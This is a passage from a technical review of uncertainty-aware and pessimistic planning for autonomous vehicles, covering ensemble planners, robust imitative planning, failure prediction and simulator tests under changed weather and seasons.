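Another digit task has no action that is safe for every image. The agent chooses an action from 0 to 9. Action *a* earns *a* + 1 if the image shows that digit and loses (*a* + 2)/9 if it does not. Choosing 9 therefore gains 10 or loses 1.22, while choosing 0 gains 1 or loses 0.22. If the digits are equally common and the agent cannot tell which one is shown, every action averages −0.1, but lower numbers bring smaller gains and losses. This is more like choosing a speed, where going faster raises both the possible gain and the possible loss.

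On clothing pictures, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 planners consistently chose lower-numbered actions than the planners that weren't pessimistic, and the 5-of-10 planner fell in between. The order was the same for letters, but the differences were smaller when the planner handled all the images together. The pessimistic planners therefore found the low-stakes actions without a label or a constant reward to identify them.

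Mohammedalamen and colleagues then added a help action that works only some of the time, and an input signal that shows when. If help is available, asking for it earns 0.05, which is better than any wrong answer but worse than correctly naming a zero. If it is unavailable, asking loses 1.22, as much as the worst mistake. The pessimistic planners asked for help with clothing far more often than the others when it was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low-numbered actions instead. Similarly, a car might pull onto the hard shoulder if there was one and otherwise slow down in its lane. However, the signal already had a meaning in training, so the planners had to use a familiar fallback sensibly in a new situation rather than discover one.

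The most pessimistic setting also performed worse on familiar images. With help available and one image considered at a time, the 1-of-20 planner named 84 per cent of ordinary digits correctly and used the help option for 10 per cent, while a planner that averaged ten networks named 99 per cent correctly. For a car, the equivalent would be slowing down now and then on an ordinary dry road, which is unnecessary caution even if it causes no crash.

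### Why caution needs enough training data

A planner with less training data might be more uncertain and therefore more cautious. To test this, Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the original help task with 600, 6,000 and 60,000 digit images (1, 10 and 100 per cent of the set). They also added random noise to the rewards, so that no single example could show the average reward for asking for help.

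With 1 per cent of the data, more pessimistic planners were no more cautious on the unfamiliar images. With 10 per cent, they again asked for help more often, and the effect was stronger than with the full dataset.

This happened because a pessimistic planner needs at least one option whose reward it can predict reliably. With 600 noisy examples, the networks had not learned that asking for help always earns about 0.25. On a picture of a boot, their predictions for asking could differ as much as their predictions for the digits, so the worst case for asking looked no better than the worst case for guessing. The training schedule probably made this worse, because each network went through the small dataset 10,000 times, compared with 100 times for the full one, and so had many chances to memorise the noise.

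With 6,000 examples, the networks had enough data to make similar predictions about the help action. Their predictions about the digits probably still varied more than those of networks trained on all 60,000 images, which would explain why the effect was strongest with 6,000.

This means a driving policy may fail to be cautious if it has too little data about the safe alternative, even when it is very uncertain about the hazard. If a car has rarely driven slowly on an open road, its models' predictions may differ as much for slow driving as for snow. Pessimism then does not favor slowing down. A useful training set would include plenty of slow driving, gentle braking and safe stops, in enough different places for the models to make similar predictions about them on an unfamiliar road.

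### A miniature road with obstacles

The driving task involves a long series of decisions, whereas each image task involves only one. The car drives on a grid of squares, in two lanes with a ditch on either side, and sees two squares ahead. Its top speed is three squares per step, so it can reach a square it could not see at the start of the step. At each step, the car can accelerate, brake, hold its speed, or move one lane left or right. A change of speed affects only later steps, so the car has to brake in advance.

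The car earns 1 point for each square it moves forward, loses 2 for each ditch square it crosses, and loses twice its speed if it drives over an obstacle. On a clear road, it earns 3 points per step at full speed. If it hits an obstacle at that speed, it loses 6 points, for a total of −3. If it hits one at a speed of 1, it loses 2 points, for a total of −1.

Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training but on the road in the test, so the networks had no data on the consequences of hitting one there. The planners drew 20 networks at a time and planned for the worst 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 of them, or for all 20. The more pessimistic the planners were, the more slowly they drove, the fewer obstacles they hit and the lower their speed when they did hit one. The planners that weren't pessimistic drove at full speed almost all the time.

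The training data don't show whether hitting an obstacle always loses points or does so only in a ditch. According to Mohammedalamen and colleagues, some of the networks extended the penalty to the road. Those networks predict −3 for hitting an obstacle there at full speed, while the others predict +3. Averaging the predictions reduces the effect of the −3, while a pessimistic planner gives it more weight and slows down.

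The design of the input probably made this generalisation easier. The networks receive separate maps of the pavement, the ditches, the car and the obstacles, and scan them with small filters that respond to the same pattern wherever it occurs. An obstacle is therefore represented the same way on the road as in a ditch. A camera-based policy lacks this advantage in snow because the hazard itself looks new.

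The training data also covered every possible transition in the familiar world, including crashes into ditch obstacles, whereas recordings of competent human drivers contain very few crashes. The planner had an exact model of how the car would move, which it would not have on ice, and was given the probability of obstacles appearing on the road. It only had to work out how bad a collision would be.

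### Unfamiliar plants in a larger world

Mohammedalamen later worked with Bowling to test the same kind of caution in a world too large for a table of states. In their 2025 paper, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, a robot waters plants in a room of 10 by 10 squares. It gains 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. It receives these rewards only in the left half of the room and has to generalise to the right half.

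The researchers first put cacti only in the right half of the environment and gave a hidden penalty of 1 for watering one. An ordinary planner with one learned reward model watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though they were represented differently in the input. This is analogous to driving onto snow at full speed.

To test pessimism, they put cacti in both halves, so the robot could learn about the penalty, and added unfamiliar plants to the right half. Three on-off values encode each type of plant: 1, 1, 0 for an ordinary plant, 0, 1, 1 for a cactus, and other combinations for the new ones. The table shows the average number of waterings per 100-step episode. The k-of-N planners used an ensemble of 500 reward models.

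| Plant in the right half | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 1, 0) | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Most of the drop in watering for the new plant 1, 0, 0 came from averaging ten models instead of relying on one. The 10-of-10 planner, which is not pessimistic, watered this plant 1.23 times per episode, compared with 4.01 for the single-model planner, though the 4.01 is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 8.02). The fairest measure of pessimism is the difference between 10-of-10 and 1-of-10, because both use the same planning method. From 10-of-10 to 1-of-10, watering fell by 39 per cent for this new plant and by about 12 per cent for ordinary plants, so the caution was only partly selective.

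Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the single model treated the plant 1, 0, 0 as a "super-plant" because it is the exact opposite of a cactus. Similarly, a driving model that has learned that dark, shiny surfaces are slippery might extrapolate that fresh snow, which is bright and matt, has excellent grip.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that settles on the policy with the best worst-case performance, even if some rewards can never be observed. The algorithm addresses the same gap in feedback, but it doesn't use disagreement in an ensemble to decide how far to generalise.

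*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with a measure of how much training data lies near the current input. The network converts each input into a list of internal features, and the method counts the training examples with similar features, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then considers every probability distribution over outcomes within a distance of log(1/α)/e from the local estimate, where e is the amount of nearby evidence and α sets how implausible a distribution must be before the method excludes it. With a tenth of the evidence, the allowed distance is ten times as large.

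This method automatically widens the range of possibilities when similar examples are scarce, which guards against an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake. Löhr and colleagues report that it avoided catastrophic decisions in classification and reinforcement learning with little loss in average performance. It would probably still fail on black ice, because it would count thousands of similar-looking wet roads as evidence about the ice.

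### Training on vehicles that respond differently

A slippery road changes how a car responds to commands, and none of the experiments above tested this. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) tested a method called CARL on vehicles and robots that respond differently than in training.

CARL is first trained in many simulated versions of a task that differ in a hidden property, such as the width of a car. An ensemble, usually of five networks, learns to predict the next state and the probability that it is catastrophic. Since the networks are not given the hidden property, their predictions must cover the whole range of possible responses. CARL then moves to a version outside that range, where it plans cautiously and continues to update its networks.

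At each step, the planner simulates many sequences of actions, scores them, carries out the first action of the best one and starts again. The more successful form of CARL scores a sequence A as

score(A) = R(A) − λ·g(A)

R(A) is the average predicted reward. For each step of the sequence, g(A) adds the share of networks whose predicted probability of a catastrophe is above a threshold β, normally 0.5. The penalty λ is so large that one network out of five exceeding the threshold at one step subtracts at least 10,000 points, while the bonus for reaching the goal in the driving task is 100. One network exceeding the threshold is therefore enough to rule out a route, unless the same happens on every alternative.

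| Task | Range in training | Hardest test | Result for this form of CARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 | Failed on nearly every attempt, but later than methods without caution |
| Run with a disabled joint | Various joints | Front foot | Reward of about 1,400, against nearly 1,200 for the best rivals |
| Drive round a right-hand corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.2 | The only method to complete the turn |
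| Rotate two balls in a robotic hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 | Higher reward and fewer drops than the two rivals tested |

The most informative comparison was with a method that used the same kind of model and the same updates as CARL but planned for the average outcome. Another method trained against an adversary that disturbed its movements, with up to 20 times as much practice as CARL. A third, trained specifically to adapt quickly, had 1,500 times as many practice episodes as CARL but did poorly on the pole and runner tasks and did not train stably on the other two.

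A second form of CARL had no catastrophe labels and instead averaged the worse half of the predicted rewards. It scored only about 750 on the running task and dropped the balls more often than the rival method with no built-in caution. Much of CARL's success therefore depended on engineers labeling the catastrophic states.

The driving task uses Duckietown, a simple driving simulator, and the planner receives the car's position, speed and steering angle rather than camera images. Touching the edge of the road counts as a catastrophe. Cutting the corner brings the car closer to the goal sooner but risks touching the edge, especially in a wide car. Zhang and colleagues ran the cautious and ordinary planners with identical network weights in a car of width 0.15. The ordinary planner clipped the corner, while the cautious one drove more slowly and got round by taking a wider turn. It sometimes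 swung very wide and reversed before completing the turn.

Nobody had instructed the planner to slow down or swing wide, so this is good evidence that both behaviours can follow from predicted harm. However, the harm was familiar from training, where narrower cars had touched the same kind of road edge, and the engineers had chosen width as the property to vary. The training data for the driving gridworld and the plant experiment also included the relevant harms, which were collisions in ditches and the penalty for watering cacti. These experiments show that a planner can predict a familiar kind of harm in a new situation, but not that it can anticipate a kind with no counterpart in its training.

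Lowering β to 0.25 made CARL treat weaker warnings as catastrophes. At this setting, it often did not turn the corner in Duckietown and occasionally hit a different edge of the road. Raising β to 0.75 worked best for familiar car widths but caused the most collisions for wide cars. The researchers could compare these settings because they could test the unfamiliar cars in simulation, but an engineer choosing β for a first snowfall would not know which setting was right.

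### From simulation to a small real car

CARL could learn from its mistakes after the change. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, remove that opportunity. Their policies train only in simulation and then have to stay within a safety limit on a real machine from the first run. Training uses domain randomisation, a common technique that varies the simulator's physics from one run to the next. To this, SPiDR adds a penalty:

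training cost = safety cost + λ × disagreement

The simulator measures the disagreement by applying the same action in the same state under several versions of the physics and calculating how much the resulting states vary. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where the outcome depends heavily on physics the engineers are unsure about.

The researchers tested the method in five runs of a remote-controlled race car and ten of a four-legged robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but badly exceeded it on both real machines, while the SPiDR policies stayed within it. On the race car, the SPiDR policies were also slower and performed better, because the ordinary policies often overshot the target. The tests used small machines and few runs, but they extend the evidence for the mechanism beyond simulation and to uncertainty about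 how a vehicle responds.

The same calculation would favor gentle driving in a full-size car if the simulator included slippery roads. At simulated friction coefficients of 0.2 and 0.7, gentle braking works equally well and adds no disagreement. If the policy requests 5 m/s² of braking, the car decelerates at 5 m/s² on the grippy road but only about 2 m/s² on the slippery one, and the policy is penalized for the difference. To avoid that penalty, it has to brake early and approach junctions slowly enough that it never needs to brake hard.

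Such a policy would drive carefully on black ice without having to recognise it, which the methods based on unfamiliar images cannot do. But As and colleagues apply the penalty only during training, and their policies choose each action from the current state alone, with no memory of how the car has responded so far. Unless the current sensor readings showed how much grip the road had, such a policy would drive just as carefully on a dry road as on ice.

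## Simulator tests of planning with uncertainty

The planners in the small test environments learned from rewards, but recordings of ordinary driving contain no rewards, only sensor data and the path the driver then took. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) applies pessimistic planning to such recordings. Its method, robust imitative planning (RIP), scores a path by how likely an expert would have been to drive it rather than by how much reward it will earn.

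### How robust imitative planning picks a path

A path in RIP is a timed list of positions, so it sets the car's speed as well as its route. The method has five steps:

1. Train several networks separately on the same recordings. From the sensor data, each network predicts the expert's next position as a bell curve with a centre and a width, then the position after that, and so on.
2. Score a candidate path under each network by adding up the logarithms of the probability densities at its positions. A high score means that the path resembles what the expert would have done.
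3. Combine the networks' scores by taking either the lowest or the mean.
4. Add a term that rises as the end of the path gets closer to the goal, and adjust the path in small steps to raise the total.
5. Pass the resulting path to a conventional controller, which works out the steering, throttle and braking.

In symbols, the worst-case planner chooses the path y that maximises

minₖ log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y)

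Here x is the sensor data, qₖ is the k-th network and G is the goal. The averaging planner uses the mean over k instead of the minimum. RIP also computes the variance of log qₖ(y | x) across the networks and treats a high variance as a sign that the scene is novel.

Suppose three networks, A, B and C, encounter their first roundabout and give these invented scores to three paths:

| Path | A | B | C | Highest | Mean | Lowest | Variance |
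|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −2 | −5 | −20 | −2 | −9 | −20 | 62 |
| Wide, over the outer kerb | −9 | −3 | −12 | −3 | −8 | −12 | 14 |
| Round the island | −5 | −6 | −7 | −5 | −6 | −7 | 0.7 |

A planner with only network A drives over the island, and one with only network B mounts the kerb. Going round ranks best whether plans are compared by their lowest score or their mean score across the networks.

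Averaging works here because the scores are logarithms of densities. A score of −20 corresponds to a density of about two billionths, and one such score lowers the mean a lot. If the planner averaged the densities themselves, A's high figure would dominate and the car would drive over the island. RIP's averaging planner is therefore already fairly pessimistic, unlike a planner that averages predicted rewards.

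The variance can miss a situation where no path looks like expert driving. If all three networks gave every path a low score of −30, the variance would be zero.

### Unfamiliar roads in the CARLA simulator

Filos and colleagues trained RIP in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on recordings of its rule-based autopilot driving in a single town. They built a closed-loop benchmark called CARNOVEL from situations missing from those recordings: seven turns at unusual angles, four hills, five roundabouts and eleven routes through busy traffic. Each method drove every route ten times with a randomised starting state. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination without having an accident or breaking the road rules.

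| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIP, lowest score | 87% | 87.5% | 42% | 63% |
| RIP, mean score | 84% | 97.5% | 38% | 65% |
| Same approach, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| One network (deep imitative model) | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Learning by cheating | 0% | 50% | 8% | 20% |
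| Its teacher, which reads the simulator's true state | 3% | 5% | 0% | 65% |

The third row is the most useful comparison because it also uses an ensemble but picks the path with the highest score from any network. On roundabouts, this optimistic planner succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and the worst-case planner succeeded in 42 per cent. So the gain comes from how the planner combines the scores, and using several networks doesn't help if the planner follows the highest score. Planning with the lowest score and planning with the mean gave similar results.

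Two of the baselines, the deep imitative model and learning by cheating, had earned nearly perfect scores on CARLA's standard challenge when trained in one town and tested in another. Filos and colleagues point out that the standard challenge allows methods to be trained on the same kinds of scenario used in the test, so it does not measure how well they handle unfamiliar ones.

The margins over the baselines are uncertain. On unusual turns, the worst-case planner's success rate is 87.1 ± 14.2 per cent, against 74.3 ± 11.3 for the single network, so the ranges overlap. The gaps are clearer on hills (97.5 ± 7.9 against 70.0 ± 10.5) and roundabouts (42.0 ± 6.3 against 20.0 ± 9.4). The paper labels the ± figures standard errors, but ±14.2 is about the spread one would expect between single rounds of seven runs. If the figures do measure that spread, the averages are more reliable than they look.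 However, the hill results come from only four hills, each tested ten times.

RIP did not always commit fewer infractions per kilometre either. On the unusual turns, the averaging planner committed 7.9 and the single network 5.6. On roundabouts, the worst-case planner committed 4.3, compared with 3.7 for learning by cheating, which completed only 8 per cent of its runs. The clearest improvement was on hills, where the averaging planner committed 0.26 and the single network 6.9. Completion rates and infraction rates differ partly because the planners drove different distances. On the unusual turns, learning by cheating covered about 208 m per run and the RIP planners about 102 m, and extra distance lowers the infraction rate even if the car never reaches its destination.

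Filos and colleagues also tested RIP on nuScenes, a dataset recorded on real streets. In Boston, the worst-case planner's path differed from the recorded one by 3.29 m on average, compared with 3.64 m for the single network. The researchers could not control how the organisers had divided the data, so this result shows better prediction on scenes absent from the training data, but not necessarily on scenes unlike those in it.

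Computing time could be an obstacle in a real car. A faster version of RIP chose from 64 fixed paths instead of adjusting one continuously, which cut the running time by a factor of 20. It did as well as the full version on familiar roads but failed on novel ones, presumably because the 64 paths came from familiar driving and did not include those the new roads required.

### Why an expert-like path need not be slow

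CARNOVEL varied road layouts and traffic but did not test snow or reduced grip. RIP assumes that its controller can follow the planned path. On ice, every network could give a high score to a path that brakes from 50 km/h within 14 m, and the car would slide past its end.

The scoring rule doesn't favour low speed either. For a single step, a network that expects the car to cover m metres, with a width of s, gives a distance d the score

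−(d − m)²/(2s²) + constant

Suppose one network predicts that the expert will cover 14 m in the next second (50 km/h) and another predicts 8 m (29 km/h), both with a width of 1 m. Leaving out the constant, a distance of 8 m scores 0 under the second network but −18 under the first. A distance of 11 m scores −4.5 under both, and any other distance has a lower worst score and a lower mean score. The planner therefore drives at about 40 km/h, halfway between the two predictions.

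RIP would never choose a speed below the slowest prediction, because slowing further lowers every network's score. If all the networks predict 50 km/h on a snowy street, RIP drives at 50 km/h. A planner with uncertain rewards can slow down if one model predicts a crash, but RIP's networks predict only what an expert would do. If the recordings contain little slow driving on open roads, the networks rate a slow path as unlike the expert's driving, so it scores poorly under the worst-case objective.

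RIP could still help with steering in snow. When the networks predict different swerves, the planner tends to choose a path that is plausible under all of them, which might keep the car in its lane when snow hides the markings. This would not be evidence that RIP is cautious about speed.

### Detecting trouble and asking an expert

For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 CARNOVEL scenes that ended in a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. They report that RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single network's score for its own path was not. At 50 km/h, a car covers 56 m in four seconds, which is just enough for the 49 m of braking needed on hard snow if the brakes respond almost at once.

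A useful detector must also give no warning on runs that end safely, and crash scenes alone can't test for that. Since every CARNOVEL route is novel, a detector that gave warnings throughout the benchmark would have caught all 50 crashes.

In the adaptive variant, AdaRIP, the alarm goes off when the variance of the chosen path exceeds a threshold. The car then follows a path supplied by an expert, stores the example and updates its networks. The researchers used validation data to set the threshold so that the alarm would miss only a chosen share of dangerous cases. In their tests, CARLA's autopilot served as the expert, and success on the hardest tasks rose as it supplied more examples.

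If AdaRIP learned to drive slowly in snow this way, it would learn that from the expert, as the agents that hand over to a mentor would. A human expert also could not answer as quickly as the simulated autopilot.

Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many examples and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. They leave both problems unsolved. A car that adapts during a snowy week might drive worse on dry roads in spring, so its operator would have to retest it in the old conditions after every update.

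### Does disagreement predict failures?

The most favourable evidence comes from Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained lane-keeping networks on images of sunny roads in the Udacity driving simulator, then examined runs in rain, fog, snow and darkness in which the car left the road. An alarm sounded when disagreement within an ensemble of these networks rose above a level rare on sunny runs.

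In the most extreme conditions, ensembles of 5, 10 and 50 networks all predicted every failure, even three seconds ahead. With 5 or 10 networks, only about 42 per cent of the alarms were correct, but with 50 there were no false alarms. In milder rain, fog and snow, an ensemble of 50 predicted every failure one or two seconds ahead, but only 70 per cent of them three seconds ahead.

However, Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms only on sunny runs. An alarm that sounded constantly in snow would have had a perfect record there, because they did not count the snowy stretches that the car drove safely. The results therefore show that disagreement rises in strange weather, but not whether it separates dangerous moments in snow from harmless ones.

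In a further set of runs, the weather stayed sunny and the failures came from deliberately faulty driving networks. The ensemble of 50 predicted all of these failures one second ahead, 97 per cent at two seconds and 81 per cent at three, with hardly any false alarms. Unusual weather cannot explain this result. The ensemble's disagreement probably rose as the car drifted into positions that competent driving rarely produces.

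Even three seconds might be too short on a slippery road. The simulated car travelled at 30 mph (48 km/h), so it would cover about 40 m in that time. Stopping from this speed takes about 46 m at a friction coefficient of 0.2, though slowing down partially could still keep the car on the road.

Real driving data gave a much less favourable result. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021) released 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. They adapted RIP to predict where other vehicles would go and trained it on Moscow scenes without rain or snow. The final test added scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, as well as scenes with rain, sleet or snow.

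The predictions got worse on the new scenes. For one version with five networks, the average error, weighted by the confidence given to each predicted path, rose from 1.03 m to 1.30 m. But the uncertainty scores barely distinguished the new scenes from the familiar ones. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen new scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, was between 49 and 53 per cent across the RIP versions. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

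The networks could make larger errors in unfamiliar places without giving higher uncertainty scores. Malinin and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the unpredictability of traffic itself, was large everywhere and may have hidden the difference between familiar and unfamiliar places. For example, a driver approaching a junction may turn left or right in any city and any weather.

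The test is harsher on RIP than it first appears, for two reasons. The networks received a detailed map and the positions and movements of road users, but no camera images, so they could detect snow only through its effect on how vehicles moved. The uncertainty score also reflected more than disagreement between networks, because single networks had a score too.

The same scores did identify difficult scenes. Malinin and colleagues replaced the predictions with the true paths one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the remaining error over the whole process. The average was 0.258 m for five networks, compared with about 0.54 m, half the initial error, if the predictions had been replaced in random order. A single network got 0.293 m against about 0.58 m for random order, so most of this ability did not depend on an ensemble.

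### Replies to the weak result

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) raised the AUROC for detecting novelty on the Yandex data to 71.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for the best earlier method it lists. Its system takes the first half of a vehicle's observed movement and predicts the second half. Because the second half has already happened, the system can measure its error immediately. The novelty score is the length of the error's gradient with respect to the inputs of the network's last layer, which measures how sharply the error changes as those inputs change. The size of the error alone gave an AUROC of 51 per cent, which is close to chance.

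An AUROC of 71 per cent means that the method ranks 29 per cent of pairs of novel and familiar scenes in the wrong order. De Vita and colleagues also used a second dataset, from which they removed certain manoeuvres before training. There, the novel scenes often produced smaller gradients than the familiar ones, which the researchers attribute to training that did not settle properly. An alarm set to respond to large gradients would have missed many of those scenes.

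The method did better at predicting crashes in a simple highway simulator. One second before impact, its AUROC was 96.1 per cent at intersections and 95.8 per cent at roundabouts, with 1,000 safe and 1,000 crashed runs per task. At 50 km/h, a car travels only its dry-road braking distance in one second, so on snow the warning would more often reduce the impact speed than prevent the crash.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead propose to stop using novelty as the target. They argue that unfamiliar scenes can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. This seems right, since a ploughed road between snowbanks can be safe even if it looks unfamiliar, while black ice can look like ordinary wet road.

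RiskMonitor is a small network that reads the internal outputs of an existing driving planner and predicts whether the planned path will lead to a collision. Its better version also compares the planned path with the predicted paths of other road users. On real recordings, it ranked risky plans better than ensembles did for all four planners tested. When it was set to catch half of the collisions, between 37 and 54 per cent of its alarms were false.

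Xiong and colleagues then connected the monitor to the brakes in a closed-loop simulator built from real street scenes. When the predicted risk was high, the car braked to a standstill. This cut the collision rate of one planner, UniAD, from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent.

That is a large reduction, but all the scenarios involved a possible collision with a stationary object, an oncoming vehicle or a vehicle coming from the side. The engineers chose the reaction, and stopping is usually the right one in such tests. RiskMonitor learns from the collisions that its planner's paths would have caused in the training data. If those data contain only dry roads, it has no examples of plans that fail because the tyres lose grip.

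Other recent work suggests smaller gains. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes EnDfuser, a planner that generates many candidate paths and uses their spread to measure uncertainty. A simple rule based on that spread raised EnDfuser's driving score in CARLA by 1.7 per cent.

Another objection to ensembles is that training several models significantly increases the resources needed for deployment, as *Mimir* (2025), which presents another planner, notes. How much this matters depends on the size of the networks. Grewal and colleagues needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image for five networks and 17.7 for fifty, but each network took up less than 5 megabytes. Five copies of a large modern planner would need much more time and memory.

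### Training against agents that seek out uncertainty

Dropout takes less computation than an ensemble and gets several answers from one network by randomly switching off some of its internal units on each pass. If the answers vary, the network counts as uncertain. Dropout may be less reliable, however. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that dropout could produce confident wrong answers on unfamiliar images and that ensembles were significantly more robust. Grewal and colleagues saw a similar difference in driving, where on average about 37 per cent of the alarms from the best dropout setting were correct, against 78 to 96 per cent for ensembles.

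Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, use dropout during training to find the situations a policy handles badly. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a scene and learn from driving among each other. Here, half of the vehicles are neutral and receive only the normal driving reward. The other half are probing agents, which receive a bonus for making their neighbours more uncertain:

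bonus at time t = average over the three nearest vehicles of [U(t) − U(t − 1)]

U is a vehicle's uncertainty, calculated over five dropout passes as the spread in the predicted value of the situation plus the disagreement about which action to take. Because the bonus depends on the change in U, a probing agent gains nothing by staying beside a neighbour that is already uncertain. It has to create new uncertainty, and find new ways to do so as the neutral vehicles learn to cope.

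All vehicles share one network, and an extra input specifies each vehicle's role. Training began with 750 million steps of ordinary driving. The bonus then increased gradually over the next 250 million steps and stayed at full strength for another 500 million. In the tests, every vehicle the policy controlled used the neutral role.

Marvi and colleagues trained the policy on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and also tested it on two other datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, without further training.

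| Test | Score with probing | Score, ordinary self-play | Collisions with probing | Collisions, ordinary self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, unseen scenes | 99.41% | 99.29% | 2.25% | 1.92% |
| nuPlan | 99.12% | 97.97% | 9.53% | 9.61% |
| Argoverse 2 | 82.39% | 78.03% | 9.84% | 9.66% |

Scores improved more on the unfamiliar datasets, as expected if the probing agents had widened the policy's experience. Adding dropout to ordinary self-play without the probing bonus lowered the Waymo score to 98.50 per cent.

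The score on nuPlan is inconsistent with the reported collision rate. Marvi and colleagues define the score as reaching the goal without a collision, but a collision rate of 9.53 per cent would leave at most 90.47 per cent of runs collision-free, so the two columns must count collisions differently. The high collision rates on nuPlan and Argoverse 2 are also partly due to the test, in which the other vehicles replayed recorded movements and did not react to the car.

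The policy also did not become obviously more cautious. On Waymo scenes, it reached its goal more often than the policy from ordinary self-play, but it also collided and left the road slightly more often. Marvi and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to active but failed attempts to reach the goal, and warn that an overly conservative agent can avoid collisions by slowing down and never arriving. This is a fair criticism of judging a policy by collisions alone, but a score that rewards arrival can also favour a policy that takes more risks.

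The uncertainty measure predicted failures. Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 vehicle runs from 10,000 unseen Waymo scenes into ten equal groups by uncertainty. In the least uncertain group, 1.01 per cent of runs ended in a collision, a departure from the road or a failure to finish, compared with 14.96 per cent in the most uncertain group. They also fitted a curve that converts uncertainty into a probability of failure, and its predictions differed from the observed rates by 1.4 percentage points on average.

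This is good evidence that uncertainty can rank traffic scenes by difficulty, even with dropout. But about 85 per cent of runs in the most uncertain group ended without a failure, so a car that braked hard in every run in that group would usually brake needlessly. The scenes also came from the same dataset as the training data, so the 14.8-fold difference does not show how well the measure works after a large distribution shift.

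Marvi and colleagues compute uncertainty during training to reward the probing agents. The neutral policy does not use it while driving, so any robustness the policy has must come from situations that the probing agents created. The agents could block a lane or cut across a junction, but they could not make the road slippery.

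## Simulator tests with changed season and weather

CARNOVEL changed the road layout, and the probing agents changed the traffic. Snow can leave both unchanged and alter only what the cameras see. Mallak and Maalouf (2026) studied this kind of change in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*. They trained driving policies in one set of conditions, usually a dry rural road on a summer day, and then tested them with up to three conditions changed at once.

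### Five factors, changed one to three at a time

The tests used VISTA, a simulator built from recordings of real drives, so the snow in its images was recorded on a real road. After each command, the simulator calculates where the command would take the car, finds the recorded image taken closest to that position, reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and redraws it from the car's new viewpoint (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *VISTA 2.0*).

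Mallak and Maalouf describe each drive by five factors:

- scene: rural or urban
- season: spring, summer, autumn or winter
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
- other road users: cars or animals

The results cover only some of the possible combinations of conditions. Snow appears only on rural roads in winter daylight, so at least two conditions change when a policy trained in summer first drives on snow.

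Each policy drove 100 runs per condition. A run lasted up to 200 steps (6.7 seconds at 30 steps per second) and ended early if the policy failed, for example by leaving its lane.

### Policies that use pretrained image features

The policies that learned directly from the driving images included a fully connected network; a convolutional network (CNN), which scans the image with small filters; and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into patches and combines information from all of them.

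Other policies used pretrained image features. An existing network, trained on a huge collection of images, converts each patch into a list of numbers. Only the small ViT that turns these lists into driving commands learns from driving data. Mallak and Maalouf tried three pretrained networks: DINO, which learned from images alone, and CLIP and BLIP-2, which learned from images paired with text. *Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a version of this approach in which the numbers for each patch depend mainly on that part of the scene, which gives the policy information about where things are.

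The table shows the success rates of policies trained on the rural summer road.

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | All unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT with BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| ViT with CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| ViT with DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| ViT, one image | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% |
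| ViT, 16 images in sequence | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 49.2% |
| CNN with memory, 16 images | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| CNN, one image | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% |

The single-image ViT and CNN succeeded in all their runs in the training conditions. A single change to those conditions lowered the ViT's success rate by 37 percentage points and the CNN's by 59. With three changes, every policy that used pretrained features still succeeded in more than 85 per cent of runs, while every other policy succeeded in fewer than half.

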